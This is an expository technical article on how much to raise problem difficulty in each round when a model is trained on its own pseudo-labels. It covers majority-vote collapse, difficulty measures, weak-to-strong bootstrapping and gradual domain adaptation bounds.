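# How fast to raise problem difficulty when a model is trained in rounds on labels it helped produce

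## Why the size of each step matters

Most machine-learning models learn from labelled examples, which are problems paired with their correct answers. People can label easy problems cheaply and almost always correctly. Labels for hard problems cost more and contain more mistakes, and there are some problems that nobody can label. One way around this is to train a model on easy problems, have it answer slightly harder ones, train it again on those answers as if they were correct, and repeat with still harder problems. Researchers call this self-training or self-improvement, and they call the model's answers pseudo-labels.

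Whoever runs the training has to decide how much harder the problems should get each round. Small increases mean more rounds, which give early mistakes many chances to spread. With large increases, the model has to label problems it cannot solve and then trains on those labels.

### Where reliable labels run out

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point out that expert labels are expensive and can be wrong. They cite evidence that people who have or are studying for a PhD get as many as 40% of highly specialised physics problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers.

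Test sets written by specialists have the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of several such sets by physics faculty and graduate researchers. In CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, they found a fault in the question or the reference answer for 30 of the 50 questions. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they examined only the 98 of 202 questions that one strong model had failed on every attempt. They found 86 of those faulty, which is therefore a minimum for the full set. The faults included wrong reference answers and questions that left out an assumption the solver needed. In either case, a model in training would lose credit for correct reasoning.

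Labels are hard to get when a problem is hard and its answer is also hard to check. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but neither can judge an answer about economic policy or the security of a large computer network well in any reasonable time. Hard problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a route through a maze, belong in the same group as Go.

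Hase and colleagues gave models of up to 70 billion parameters only easy labelled examples and tested them on hard questions. The models usually improved 70% to 100% as much as they would have with labelled hard examples. They also found signs that the benefit shrinks once the gap in difficulty between training and test problems is large enough. So training in rounds is worthwhile only where training once on easy data falls short.

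### The training loop

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) gives a clean version of the procedure, in which difficulty is a whole number *d*.

1. Collect seed data: problems of difficulty up to *d*₀, with reliable labels.
2. Train a first model, *M*₀, on the seed data.
3. Take unlabelled problems of difficulty up to *d*₁, a little above *d*₀, and have *M*₀ answer them. Its answers become the pseudo-labels.
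4. Optionally, apply a filter that throws out suspect pseudo-labels.
5. Train again on the seed data together with the surviving pseudo-labels. The result is *M*₁.
6. Move up to difficulty *d*₂, with *M*₁ now doing the labelling, and carry on.

A round is one cycle of labelling, training and raising the difficulty. The difficulty increment, or step, is the difference between one round's top difficulty and the next. Lee and colleagues keep the seed data in the mixture throughout, which makes sense because only those labels are known to be correct. They draw half of each round's training examples from the newest pseudo-labels and spread the other half across all the older data.

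With language models, the difficulty levels are less tidy. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, with answers for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. On such a coarse scale, difficulty can rise by at most two steps beyond the labelled problems. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 2,000 labelled mathematics problems rated 3.0 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale and 18,000 unlabelled ones rated 5.0 to 10.0.

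In one method, the model attempts each unlabelled problem several times. If all the attempts agree, the shared answer becomes the label. If they disagree a little, the model reviews its candidate answers and settles on one. If they disagree a lot, the problem waits for a later round. The strictness of this agreement filter determines how much the difficulty rises each round, so nobody sets the increase by hand.

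### What small and large steps cost

Suppose a model starts with reliable labels up to level 10 and the goal is level 100. Getting there takes 90 rounds in steps of one level, but only nine in steps of ten. Each round requires a labelling run and a training run, and it puts that round's mistakes into the training set of the next labeller. In addition experiments by Lee and colleagues, such mistakes piled up until accuracy crashed, which they call an error avalanche.

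Small steps are not automatically safer than large ones, because label errors can accumulate over the extra rounds. As a rough example, suppose each one-level round preserves 99% of the previous round's label accuracy. Ten rounds then preserve 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so a single ten-level step does better only if it preserves more than that. Errors may not multiply this way in real training, because a model can learn the right rule from labels that include some wrong ones. Even so, choosing a step size requires comparing the damage from one large step with the accumulated damage from many small ones.

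A model answers well only up to some distance past its training data, which limits how large a step can be. Lee and colleagues call this usable stretch the "safe range". Measuring it directly requires correct answers to the harder problems, but the procedure is meant to work without those answers.

### How a large step fails depends on who supplies the labels

With the simplest kind of label, a single answer from the model itself, label accuracy equals the model's accuracy at the new difficulty level. If a step takes the model from problems it gets right 60% of the time to problems it gets right 40% of the time, label accuracy drops by 20 points. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Compositional Self-Improvement* that a model most needs supervision on harder problems, where its own predictions are least reliable.

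A majority vote takes the most common answer among several attempts, or among several models. Take a problem with two possible answers and five independent votes, each correct with probability 0.6. The vote comes out right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

With a majority vote of five answers, 60% individual accuracy becomes about 68%, and 40% becomes about 32%. Voting moves accuracy away from 50%, and more votes move it further. With 101 votes, 60% becomes about 98% and 40% becomes about 2%. If a step in difficulty lowers individual accuracy from 60% to 40%, label accuracy falls by 20 points with single answers, about 36 points with five votes, and about 96 points with 101.

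Most real problems have more than two possible answers, so the correct one only needs to be the most common. Suppose it gets 40% of the attempts. A vote over many attempts will nearly always miss it if one wrong answer gets 45%, but will nearly always find it if six wrong answers get 10% each. This is why Lee and colleagues could raise label accuracy on one multiplication task from 31% to 93.3% by keeping only answers that at least four of five separately trained models agreed on.

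The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because attempts by one model share that model's biases. Average accuracy doesn't show how those biases are spread across problems. A model with 60% average accuracy might always solve six problems in ten and repeat the same wrong answer on each of the other four, in which case voting would leave its accuracy at 60%.

The share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training rewards the attempts that match the wrong answer, so that answer becomes more frequent and wins the next vote by a larger margin. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on AIME25, a set of competition problems far too hard for it. Hardly any of the voted labels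 were correct, yet the share of attempts giving the most common answer climbed towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Sampling more attempts per problem reduces chance variation in the vote but leaves a wrong majority in place.

This slide can happen even when the model starts with moderate accuracy. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on its own majority votes began at 44.0% accuracy and ended at 2.4%. By then it answered "1" to nearly every problem, and 1 was the correct answer to about 2.4% of them. Its training reward rose throughout, from 1.354 to 1.996, so anyone watching only the reward would have missed the collapse. None of these runs raised the difficulty in planned steps, but they are relevant to step size because a large step fills a round with problems whose majority answer is wrong.

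A filter can withhold the label when the vote is weak. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) requires the leading answer to have both a large enough share of the attempts and a clear lead over the runner-up. Weak majorities are especially harmful under a common training method, group relative policy optimization, which scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the average for that problem. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share *f* of attempts match the label, each match scores √((1−*f*)/*f*). This is 1 when half the attempts match and 3 when only a tenth do, so training reinforces each matching attempt most strongly when the majority is weakest. Because the filter measures only agreement, it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

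A checker is a program or rule that separates correct answers from incorrect ones without relying on the model to judge them. With a sound checker, wrong answers never become labels, so the harm from a large step is that it leaves too few labels. If the pass rate (the share of attempts that are correct) is 60%, five attempts at a problem produce at least one correct answer 99% of the time. At 40%, they do so 92% of the time, so the drop that wrecked the majority vote barely matters here. At 1%, they do so only about 5% of the time, and a round of a hundred problems yields labels for about five. Those five will tend to be the easiest of the hundred, so the real step is smaller than the planned one.

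Under group relative scoring, a problem that the model fails on every attempt contributes nothing to training, because no attempt scores above the group's average. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids problems that are too hard or too easy by drawing its 500 training problems from those that a selector model solves 30% to 50% of the time.

Checkers make mistakes too. In maze experiments, Lee and colleagues found that checking each move of a proposed path was a much better filter than checking only where it ended. Checkers can also reject correct answers. Ansari and colleagues audited 56 PHYBench questions on which a rule-based grader had rejected every attempt by a strong model, and they attributed 40 of these failures to the grader. In one case, it gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same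 quantity. Such a checker discards correct labels, which are already scarce on hard problems.

### Origins of the idea

This procedure combines two older ideas. Training a model on its own predictions goes back at least to Scudder in 1965 and Yarowsky in 1995. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) cites both for the method's long record of success, along with newer evidence that repeating it can fail catastrophically. Ordering examples from easy to hard draws partly on animal training, where the practice is called shaping, and on Elman's 1993 experiments on teaching a network a simple grammar. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave the ordering its modern name. In one of its experiments, a network trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving to rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. The best results came from spending half of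 the allowed training time on the easy shapes. One increase in difficulty was enough, but all the labels were correct in both stages.

In *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) used the model's own fit to determine which examples were easy. Their algorithm includes an example when its loss, a measure of how badly the model fits it, falls below a threshold. In their experiments the threshold rose by 30% at each iteration, which is already a step size, though again the true labels were known throughout. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* later pointed out that a curriculum fixed in advance does not use feedback from the learner, and that a self-paced one cannot use prior knowledge about which problems are easy.

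Christiano and colleagues trained a model without a supply of correct labels. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, the person combines the answers, and the model trains on the result. Each increase in difficulty can therefore be no larger than the gap between what one copy of the model can do and what a person can do with several copies. Their experiments used a hand-written program in place of the person, and Shin and colleagues have since tested a closely related idea.

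The most direct early test of small steps against large ones varied model size rather than problem difficulty. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small model label data for a much larger one. They compared this with bootstrapping, in which the small model labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a still larger one. On chess puzzles, going through two intermediate sizes clearly beat the single jump, especially for the largest models. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks in preliminary trials, and it did not help at all in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

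Burns and colleagues have a sensible explanation for why smaller steps helped more on chess than on the other two tasks. On chess, training on the weak labels closed a smaller share of the gap between the two models when the gap was larger. On the other two tasks, that share did not shrink as the gap grew, so there was little to gain from splitting the gap into smaller steps.

Later trials also had mixed results. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports better results with an intermediate model between various weak models and Mistral-7B. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) put GPT-3.5 Turbo between a weak model and GPT-4o mini. This gave some protection against lost accuracy, but the damage to the stronger model was still too great.

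## How difficulty is measured

A step size is the difference between two difficulty scores, so it is only as meaningful as the scores. Moving from 10-digit to 11-digit sums is a step of one digit, and moving from level 3 to level 4 of a competition set is a step of one level. On either scale, steps of the same size can lower a model's accuracy by different amounts. Some difficulty measures also require correct answers, which training in rounds is meant to do without.

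### Structural size

For problems that a program can generate, the simplest measure is size. Lee and colleagues use the number of digits in the longer number for arithmetic, the length of the string for copying, and the number of moves or junctions for mazes. Nobody has to solve or rate the problems to measure their difficulty, and the program can produce any number of them at an exact level.

Lee and colleagues rank multiplication problems by distance from the training data rather than by the amount of work. They rank multiplying a six-digit number by a one-digit number as harder than multiplying two five-digit numbers, because their model's first training set contained no number longer than five digits. Done by hand, the first problem takes six single-digit products and the second takes 25. Distance is more useful than the amount of work for deciding whether to trust a model's labels, but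 it depends on what the model was trained on. Multiplying two five-digit numbers might well be harder for a model trained only on long numbers times single digits.

Problems of the same size can also differ a lot. Addition problems, for example, differ in how many columns produce a carry. A column does so when its digits, plus any incoming carry, add up to 10 or more. With random digits, this happens 45% of the time without an incoming carry and 55% of the time with one. Only about one in 160,000 random sums of two 20-digit numbers has a carry in every column, so a round of 50,000 training sums will usually contain none.

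Lee and colleagues built a separate test set with at least 500 sums for each length of carry chain. They used it to test models that had been through ten rounds and had trained on their own answers to sums of up to 19 digits. Models that wrote the units digit first were nearly perfect at every chain length. Accuracy fell to 80% at 20 cascading carries for models that wrote answers in the usual order, where the first digit can depend on a carry from the last column. Random 20-digit sums would hardly have shown this drop, because very few of them contain such long carry chains.

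Outside arithmetic, the nearest equivalent to size is the number of reasoning steps, but it predicts accuracy inconsistently. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), which uses synthetic deduction tasks, accuracy generally declined as the built-in difficulty rose. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 406 questions on Indian financial regulation into easy, medium and hard by the number of steps they required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models.

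### Human ratings

Much of the work on competition mathematics uses a 1-to-10 scale from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a company that prepares students for contests. In the version that *Less is More Tokens* (2025) reproduces, level 1 covers beginners' problems, such as the first 20 questions of the AMC 8, a middle-school contest. Level 4 covers the last questions of the high-school AMC 12, and level 7 covers tougher olympiad problems that need technical knowledge.

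AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* page describes these numbers as approximate and warns that many are not directly comparable because contests have different rules. The research group Epoch AI notes that the scale rates contests, and that a separate scale by the US olympiad coach Evan Chen rates individual olympiad problems. An AoPS rating is therefore a rough guide to the difficulty of any one problem.

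Large datasets need ratings for problems from contests that the page does not list. *Omni-MATH* (2024) gets these ratings by showing GPT-4o some rated problems and asking it to rate the rest, in increments as small as a quarter of a point. Yu and colleagues separate their labelled problems from their unlabelled ones by half a point on this scale, which could easily be less than the error in the ratings.

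Language models are poor at estimating how hard people find a question. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared difficulty ratings from more than 20 models with results from real students, including over 300 medical students for each medical question. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.13 on medical questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results, and pooling the ratings did not reliably improve the correlation.

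MATH rates problems within each subject, from level 1 for the easiest to level 5 for the hardest. Level 3 problems in algebra and number theory need not be equally hard, so a schedule that moves up one level in every subject may raise difficulty by different amounts in each.

Even perfect human ratings would measure difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which uses Dutch word puzzles, most models did better on puzzles that more people had solved, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found the opposite mismatch on the topics that were hardest for models. Five French speakers did gradually worse from beginner to expert questions, while models stayed close to random guessing at every level. Beginner questions are therefore not an easier starting point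 for a model that knows nothing about a topic.

### Pass rate

The pass rate measures how difficult each problem is for the model being trained. It requires several attempts per problem and an answer key or a checker.

It is also a noisy measure. If the true pass rate is *p* and the model makes *n* independent attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model's true success rate on a problem is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 18 percentage points with eight attempts and about 9 with 32. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts.

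Suppose a trainer makes eight attempts at each problem and keeps those with a measured pass rate of 30% to 50%, which means three or four correct attempts. The trainer will keep a problem with a true pass rate of 70% about 18% of the time, and will leave out one with a true rate of 50% about half the time. Eight attempts is nevertheless a common choice. For example, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses it to divide tasks into easy and hard.

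A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and the problem will then look the same as one it never solves. More attempts would distinguish these two cases, but not a problem just beyond the model's ability from one far beyond it, since both have a pass rate near zero. Pass rate is therefore good for finding problems at the edge of a model's ability but bad for measuring how far past that edge a large increase in difficulty would go.

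Training changes the model, so pass rates also go out of date. *DARE* (2026) corrects old estimates by giving more weight to recorded attempts that the current model would be more likely to produce. The corrected estimates had close to the same error as estimates from fresh attempts, which still have the sampling error described above.

### Frequency of the majority answer

Without correct answers to compare with, a trainer can estimate a problem's difficulty by counting how often the most common answer appears. A higher share suggests an easier problem. Yu and colleagues' agreement filter also uses entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

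When difficulty is measured by how often a model's answers agree, a problem looks easy even if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If the most common answer has a share *f* above one half, the pass rate is *f* when that answer is correct and at most 1 − *f* when it is wrong. At 80% agreement, the pass rate is therefore either 80% or at most 20%, and agreement alone can't distinguish the two cases.

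Small samples also make agreement look higher than it is. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the leading answer in eight attempts will have an average share of about 64%. Agreement also depends on the number of possible answers, and on a yes-or-no question it can't fall below 50%. The same agreement threshold is therefore a different standard for yes-or-no questions than for open-ended problems.

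Agreement among separately trained models is better evidence only if the models make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that voting worked less well on harder multiplication when all five models trained on the same self-generated data than when each model trained on its own data.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It starts with a table showing which test takers answered which questions correctly, and estimates the ability of every test taker and the difficulty of every question together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

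P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the test taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance of success is 73%. One unit of extra difficulty lowers it to 50%, and another lowers it to 27%.

The same one-unit increase in difficulty lowers accuracy less on easy questions. Raising a problem from three units below a model's ability to two units below lowers the model's chance of success from 95% to 88%. Each added unit always divides the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, by about 2.7. If the formula holds, a trainer who wants single-answer labels to be at least 88% correct must choose new problems at least two units below the model's ability.

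*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimates problem difficulty with thousands of language models as the test takers, using published results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For MATH, the data covered 4,437 models and 1,324 problems. The estimates carried over to Qwen3 models, which had not been used to produce them: their accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the problems to the hardest.

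The difficulty scores mostly correlated weakly with human measures. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but at −0.08 on MATH. Answer length correlated with difficulty at 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Li and colleagues applied the same formula to their smaller group of models and found that many questions hard for students were easy for the models.

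Item response theory needs correct answers and results from many other models, so it cannot score a problem that none of them has tried. It also gives each problem a single difficulty for all models. If problem A is rated easier than problem B, the formula predicts that every model will do better on A. That prediction fails for a model with an unusual gap in its knowledge, or for one trained on an unusual mix of problems, as models trained in rounds tend to be.

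### Problems that mark a boundary between levels

*Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) ranks models from weakest to strongest and keeps only the problems whose results are consistent with that ranking. A problem is "transitional" at a given level if every model below that level fails it and every model at or above that level solves it. The paper excludes any problem that a weaker model solves and a stronger one fails.

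In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K, and six copies saved during training were chosen so that their accuracies were about five points apart. Of 6,500 training problems, 2,092 were transitional. A fresh copy of the model then trained on these problems from the lowest level to the highest. It did better than copies trained on the same problems in random or reverse order. It also did better than copies trained on ordinary GSM8K problems, either in random order or sorted by length, number of reasoning steps, or how many models in the series solved them.

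Under the Rasch model, when every model attempts every problem, the number of models that solve a problem determines its place in the difficulty order. For transitional problems, that order is the same as the order of levels. So in that last comparison, any advantage over the Rasch order must come largely from which problems Inamdar and colleagues kept.

They also trained a chess model that can play at different strengths. At each strength, they trained it on puzzles from a single difficulty level and tested it on problems one level above its current level. Training on puzzles from that next level almost always gave the largest improvement. This is the most direct evidence here for small steps, but the test favours them because its problems came from that same next level. Testing on problems several levels higher would better show whether a larger step could work.

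With a 0.5-billion-parameter model and its own saved copies, however, going up through the levels only matched random sampling from all of GSM8K. The method also needs correct answers and either stronger models or copies from an earlier training run. Inamdar and colleagues assigned levels to 539 problems in a second dataset without running the whole series of models on them, by matching them to transitional problems with similar text. Going up through those levels again worked best.

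### Whether distance predicts how far ability carries

A difficulty scale is most useful for choosing step sizes if a larger gap between training and test problems reliably means less transfer. Hase and colleagues found that the gap mattered only modestly. They score transfer as a share of the improvement available from hard training data:

(accuracy after easy data − accuracy with no data) / (accuracy after hard data − accuracy with no data)

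All three accuracies are measured on hard test questions. With ten example questions in the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model recovered 74% of the improvement on college science and mathematics questions when the examples were at 8th-grade level, and 57% when they were at 3rd-grade level. That drop of 17 percentage points is small for a difference of five school years.

Kordi and colleagues found much narrower transfer. They divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups by item response difficulty, trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Gains were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank with distance, eventually becoming losses compared with the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but its performance fell quickly from the sixth group up. The pattern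 varied by dataset, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, training produced almost no gain on any group.

The studies disagree partly because they measure difficulty on different scales. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures. Their seven measures correlated only weakly with one another, although accuracy fell as difficulty rose on each. Kordi and colleagues argue that many questions that are hard for people are easy for models. A jump from easy to hard on a human scale can therefore be small for the model.

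The two scores also measure different things. Suppose a model gets 60% of hard questions right without training, 62% after training on hard data and 61.6% after training on easy data. Hase and colleagues' score would be 80%, because easy data gives 1.6 of the 2 points gained from hard data, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of 1.6 points. Kordi and colleagues also left out results for training and testing on the same group, so their experiment does not show how much hard data would have helped. Both results can hold if easy data helps nearly as much as hard data but neither helps much.

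The training method may matter as much as the difficulty scale. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and updated every parameter. Hase and colleagues used lighter methods, such as putting examples in the prompt, and suggest that easy data draws out knowledge the model already has. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained only on simpler problems improved on harder ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, transferred best to harder problems.

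In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, reinforcement learning on easy tasks in a simulated shopping site raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard tasks by 60.1 points. Much of that gain may have come from learning how to use the site, which easy and hard tasks both require. If so, the difficulty gap was a poor guide to transfer, because the model lacked the same skill at both levels.

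*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that distance had little effect in on-policy distillation, where a stronger model supplies the training signal for a weaker model's own attempts. Training on grade-school problems and training on problems rated above 8 out of 9 led to average scores within two points of each other. Both generally did worse than training on a mixture of difficulties.

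## Theory of step size when nothing corrects the labels

The proofs most relevant to step size concern data that drifts, not problems that get harder. For example, a classifier trained on old yearbook photographs becomes less accurate on newer ones as fashions and cameras change. Researchers call each batch of similar data a domain. The labelled data at the start are the source domain, the data the model must eventually classify are the target domain, and the unlabelled batches in between are intermediate domains.

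In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) analysed a simple way to cross such a sequence, which they call gradual self-training. It is the usual training loop, except that each round moves to the next domain instead of to harder problems, and the classifier reaches the target after *T* steps. Each round trains only on the newest pseudo-labels, without the seed data that Lee and colleagues keep throughout.

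### The largest safe step

Kumar and colleagues measure a step by the Wasserstein-infinity distance between one domain and the next. This is the length of the longest move when every point in one domain is matched with a point in the next so that the longest move is as short as possible. They calculate it separately for each of two classes and take the larger result, so a step is small only if every example moves a short way.

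The classifier's margin, the gap between its decision boundary and the data, limits the step size. For a linear classifier whose weight vector has length at most *R*, the target margin in training is 1/*R*. The theorem requires the largest shift, ρ, to be smaller than 1/*R*. If every point starts on the correct side of the boundary, at least 1/*R* away, and moves less than 1/*R*, no point can cross. All the pseudo-labels are then correct, and retraining restores the full margin before the next step.

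In a simple example, two tight clusters sit on opposite sides of the origin, each one unit from a boundary that runs between them. Rotating both by 50 degrees moves each point about 0.85 units, so each cluster stays on its own side. Retraining then turns the boundary by 50 degrees too, so the classifier can handle another 50-degree rotation. A single rotation of 100 degrees, however, carries both clusters across the original boundary, so the original classifier labels every point wrongly. The swapped labels still separate the clusters perfectly, so retraining on them leaves every point wrong. Kumar and colleagues prove that one jump can fail this completely in cases where two gradual steps, with unlimited data, would make no errors.

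### How errors grow with the number of steps

Most classifiers start with some error. Let α₀ be the source classifier's loss, which counts each wrong answer as 1 and each correct answer inside the margin as a fraction. Let *s* = ρ*R* be the share of the margin that the largest step uses up, and let *n* be the number of unlabelled examples in each domain. With high probability, the final loss on the target is at most

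(2/(1 − *s*))^(*T* + 1) × (α₀ + sampling error)

where the sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. Smaller steps reduce the factor in brackets, but more steps raise its exponent.

Suppose the total drift equals one margin, data are unlimited and the starting loss is 0.1%. A single jump breaks the condition. Two steps of half a margin each give a factor of 4 and a bound of 4³ × 0.1% = 6.4%. Three steps give a factor of 3 and a bound of 3⁴ × 0.1% = 8.1%. With ten steps, the total multiplier is about 6,500, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. This pessimistic bound is therefore lowest with two steps, the fewest the condition allows.

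The factor is at least 2, however small the step. This partly reflects real behavior, since Kumar and colleagues show that one round of self-training can double the loss even when the data have not shifted. Without drift, though, the loss grows at most linearly over repeated rounds, to no more than (*T* + 1)α₀.

With drift, the loss can grow exponentially. In some constructed sequences, it at least doubles every two steps after an initial delay, until it reaches 50%. Starting from 1%, it gets there in at most 14 steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. But if each class forms a round Gaussian cluster, the clusters move slowly enough, and the first classifier is close to the best one, an idealised version of the method recovers the best classifier at every step. So errors need not accumulate, provided that retraining on mostly correct labels fixes the mistakes.

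A step can also be small for one class and large for another. *ADAPT* (2025) applies the bound to detecting malware, which changes faster than harmless software. If a step uses 60% of the margin for malware and 20% for harmless software, the error factor for malware is twice as large. Similarly, moving up one level in every school subject at once can be a larger step in some subjects than in others.

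### Experiments with gradual drift

Kumar and colleagues compared gradual self-training with three alternatives on synthetic clusters, rotated handwritten digits, and yearbook photographs. The digit classifier had labels only for images rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, and its test images were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. In each round of self-training, they discarded the 10% of examples on which the classifier was least confident. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target domain.

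| Training | Synthetic clusters | Rotated digits | Yearbook photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Source labels only | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

On the digits, the methods in the last two rows both used the intermediate images, but only gradual self-training took them in order, which raised accuracy from 38.0% to 87.9%.

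A second experiment kept the same source and target but changed the intermediate domains. Each of the 20 domains mixed barely rotated digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, and the share of the latter rose by one-twentieth each time. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5%, against 33.0% for going directly to the target. The mixture changed slowly, but each newly added image was still rotated far beyond anything the classifier could label. A schedule that slowly raises the share of very hard problems has the same weakness, because the average difficulty rises slowly but each added problem is still very hard.

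Small steps also achieve little if training leaves the classifier unchanged. This can happen because the classifier already predicts the labels it produced. Regularization, which restrains how closely a model fits its data, makes it re-establish a margin around the new points. In a separate comparison on the rotated digits, removing regularization cut accuracy from 83.8% to 45.8%, and replacing firm labels with the classifier's own probabilities cut it to 44.1%. Even with more data (20,000 images per domain), accuracy was 55.1% without regularization and 87.4% with it.

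### Deriving a best number of steps

In practice, a fairly large number of steps often helps, which the exponential bound does not explain. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound in which errors add instead of multiplying:

ε_T ≤ ε₀ + O(*T*Δ + *T*/√*n*) + Õ(1/√(*nT*))

Here ε₀ is the first classifier's error on the source and ε_T is the last classifier's error on the target. *T* is the number of steps, *n* is again the number of unlabelled examples per domain, and Δ is the average distance between neighbouring domains. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic ones. The bound works with any standard Wasserstein distance, including those that average over all the moves, so a few outliers need not greatly increase the measured size of a step.

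*T*Δ is the total length of the route. If the target lies at distance *L* and the steps follow the shortest route, *T*Δ equals *L* for any number of steps. The term *T*/√*n* grows with the number of steps because every round adds sampling error. The last term shrinks as *T* grows because *T* domains contain *nT* examples.

Write *a* and *b* for the hidden factors of these two terms, and treat them as constants. The part of the bound that depends on *T* is then

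*aT*/√*n* + *b*/√(*nT*)

One more step adds *a*/√*n* to the first term. It reduces the second by (*b*/√*n*) × (1/√*T* − 1/√(*T* + 1)), which is approximately *b*/(2√*n* × *T*^(3/2)). The best *T* is where the cost and the saving are equal:

*a* = *b*/(2*T*^(3/2)), so *T* = (*b*/2*a*)^(2/3)

For example, with the invented values *n* = 40,000, *a* = 1 and *b* = 54, the formula gives *T* = 27^(2/3) = 9.

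| Steps | Growing term | Shrinking term | Sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| 9 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| 16 | 8.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 5.4% | 17.9% |

The best number of steps depends entirely on constants that the theory does not supply. With *a* = *b* = 1, the formula gives 0.63, so a single step is best. Wang and colleagues use a slightly different version, which caps the average step length at Δ_max and uses that maximum to calculate the error from every step. With all constants set to 1, their optimum is also below one step. The best number is then *L*/Δ_max, the fewest steps that can cover the distance to the target. The bound does not determine how large Δ_max can safely be. Only the earlier margin condition addresses that.

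The derivation also assumes that every extra step comes with *n* new examples. If a trainer instead divides a fixed total of *N* examples among the steps, then *n* = *N*/*T*. The growing term becomes *aT*^(3/2)/√*N*, and the shrinking term becomes *b*/√*N*, which no longer depends on *T*. Fewer steps are then always better under this bound, because the benefit of extra steps in the original derivation comes from the added data, not from making each step smaller.

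The bound also doesn't show that gradual self-training beats keeping the original classifier. Its proof uses a lemma that limits how much any fixed classifier's error can change between two domains, in proportion to the distance between them. Applied directly to the source and target, the lemma limits the original classifier's target error to ε₀ plus a constant times *L*, without the sampling error that retraining adds. The proof also assumes that each new classifier reproduces its predecessor's labels on the training sample, so it doesn't account for corrected mistakes, which are the main reason to retrain.

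Experiments support an intermediate optimum. Wang and colleagues found that target error fell and then rose as they added steps, on rotated digits, recoloured digits, yearbook photographs and forest survey data. But they held the number of examples per step fixed, so runs with more steps also had more data.

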